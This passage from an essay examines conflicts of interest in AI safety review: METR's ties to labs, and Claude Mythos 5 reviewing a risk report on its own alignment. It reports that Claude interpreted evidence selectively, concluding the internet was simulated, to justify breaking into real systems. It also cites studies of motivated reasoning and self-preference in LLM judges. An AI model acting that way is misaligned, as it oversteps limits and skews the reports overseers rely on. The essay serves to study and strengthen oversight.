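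The point about authority is the most damaging, because METR couldn't fix it by being fairer. The funding argument is weaker. METR confirms that companies have provided access and tokens, but Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone meant the RAND money for METR. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it doesn't depend on one $10 million grant.

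Social ties are harder to assess. Getting to know the client made no significant difference in Moore and colleagues' experiment, but a brief meeting is very different from years of friendship. A METR employee's friends at a lab may also be the people most worried about its models. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, so these ties don't prevent criticism, but we can't tell from those disagreements whether a more distant reviewer would have gone further.

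An outside team could ask for the raw results first, write down its own estimate of the risk, and only then read the company's. This would take little extra work and would not depend on who METR's friends are. Auditors who learned a senior partner's opinion before assessing the evidence judged the evidence to be more consistent with that opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's reasoning and its evidence together in the risk report.

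### AI models as reviewers

Anthropic's August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had internal access, took 24 minutes, and stated its conflict of interest in the review. The conflict is serious because Mythos 5 was among the models whose alignment was in question.

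When a model reviews an assessment of its own safety, its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve any favorable assessment, while a well-aligned model would approve a sound one. Its criticism is more useful, because people can check a specific flaw without trusting the model that pointed it out.

Claude has also misread evidence in its own favour. When Anthropic re-examined the cases in which its models had broken into real systems, it found that Claude's reasoning had favoured the conclusion that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic classed this as misalignment and described it as selective interpretation that helped justify the model's actions. Anthropic also regretted relying on Claude's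 statements about its beliefs. Its later diagnosis drew on other evidence, including repeated runs of the model from points in the original transcripts.

Experiments have found related biases in other language models. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues gave eight models identities such as a political affiliation. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read evidence about gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Instructions designed to remove the bias mostly failed, much as the instruction to be fair failed with people in 1984. Telling a model to act as a member of a company's safety team also gives it an identity, although nobody has shown that this identity has a similar effect.

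Models can also favour their own work. A model that prefers its own answer may have given the better one, so Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), used questions with answers they could check. Much of the preference was deserved, because stronger models were more often right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference. Both experiments used models that are well out of date, so the size of the effects may have changed.

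An AI reviewer has one advantage over a human, because a company can start a fresh copy of the model that has never seen a study's result, while a person who has read the result can't forget it. The company could give one copy the real report of a trial and another copy the same report with the result reversed, then compare the faults each copy lists. Lord, Ross and Lepper used 48 students and two invented studies to make a similar comparison, which a company could repeat for every important test in a review.

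The comparison would miss a leniency that affects both copies equally, such as a reluctance to criticise the company that trained them. The model might also notice that someone had altered the report if any table or example didn't match the reversed headline figure. For simple trials, it is easy to make them match, and people could then recheck any fault that appeared in only one of the two lists.
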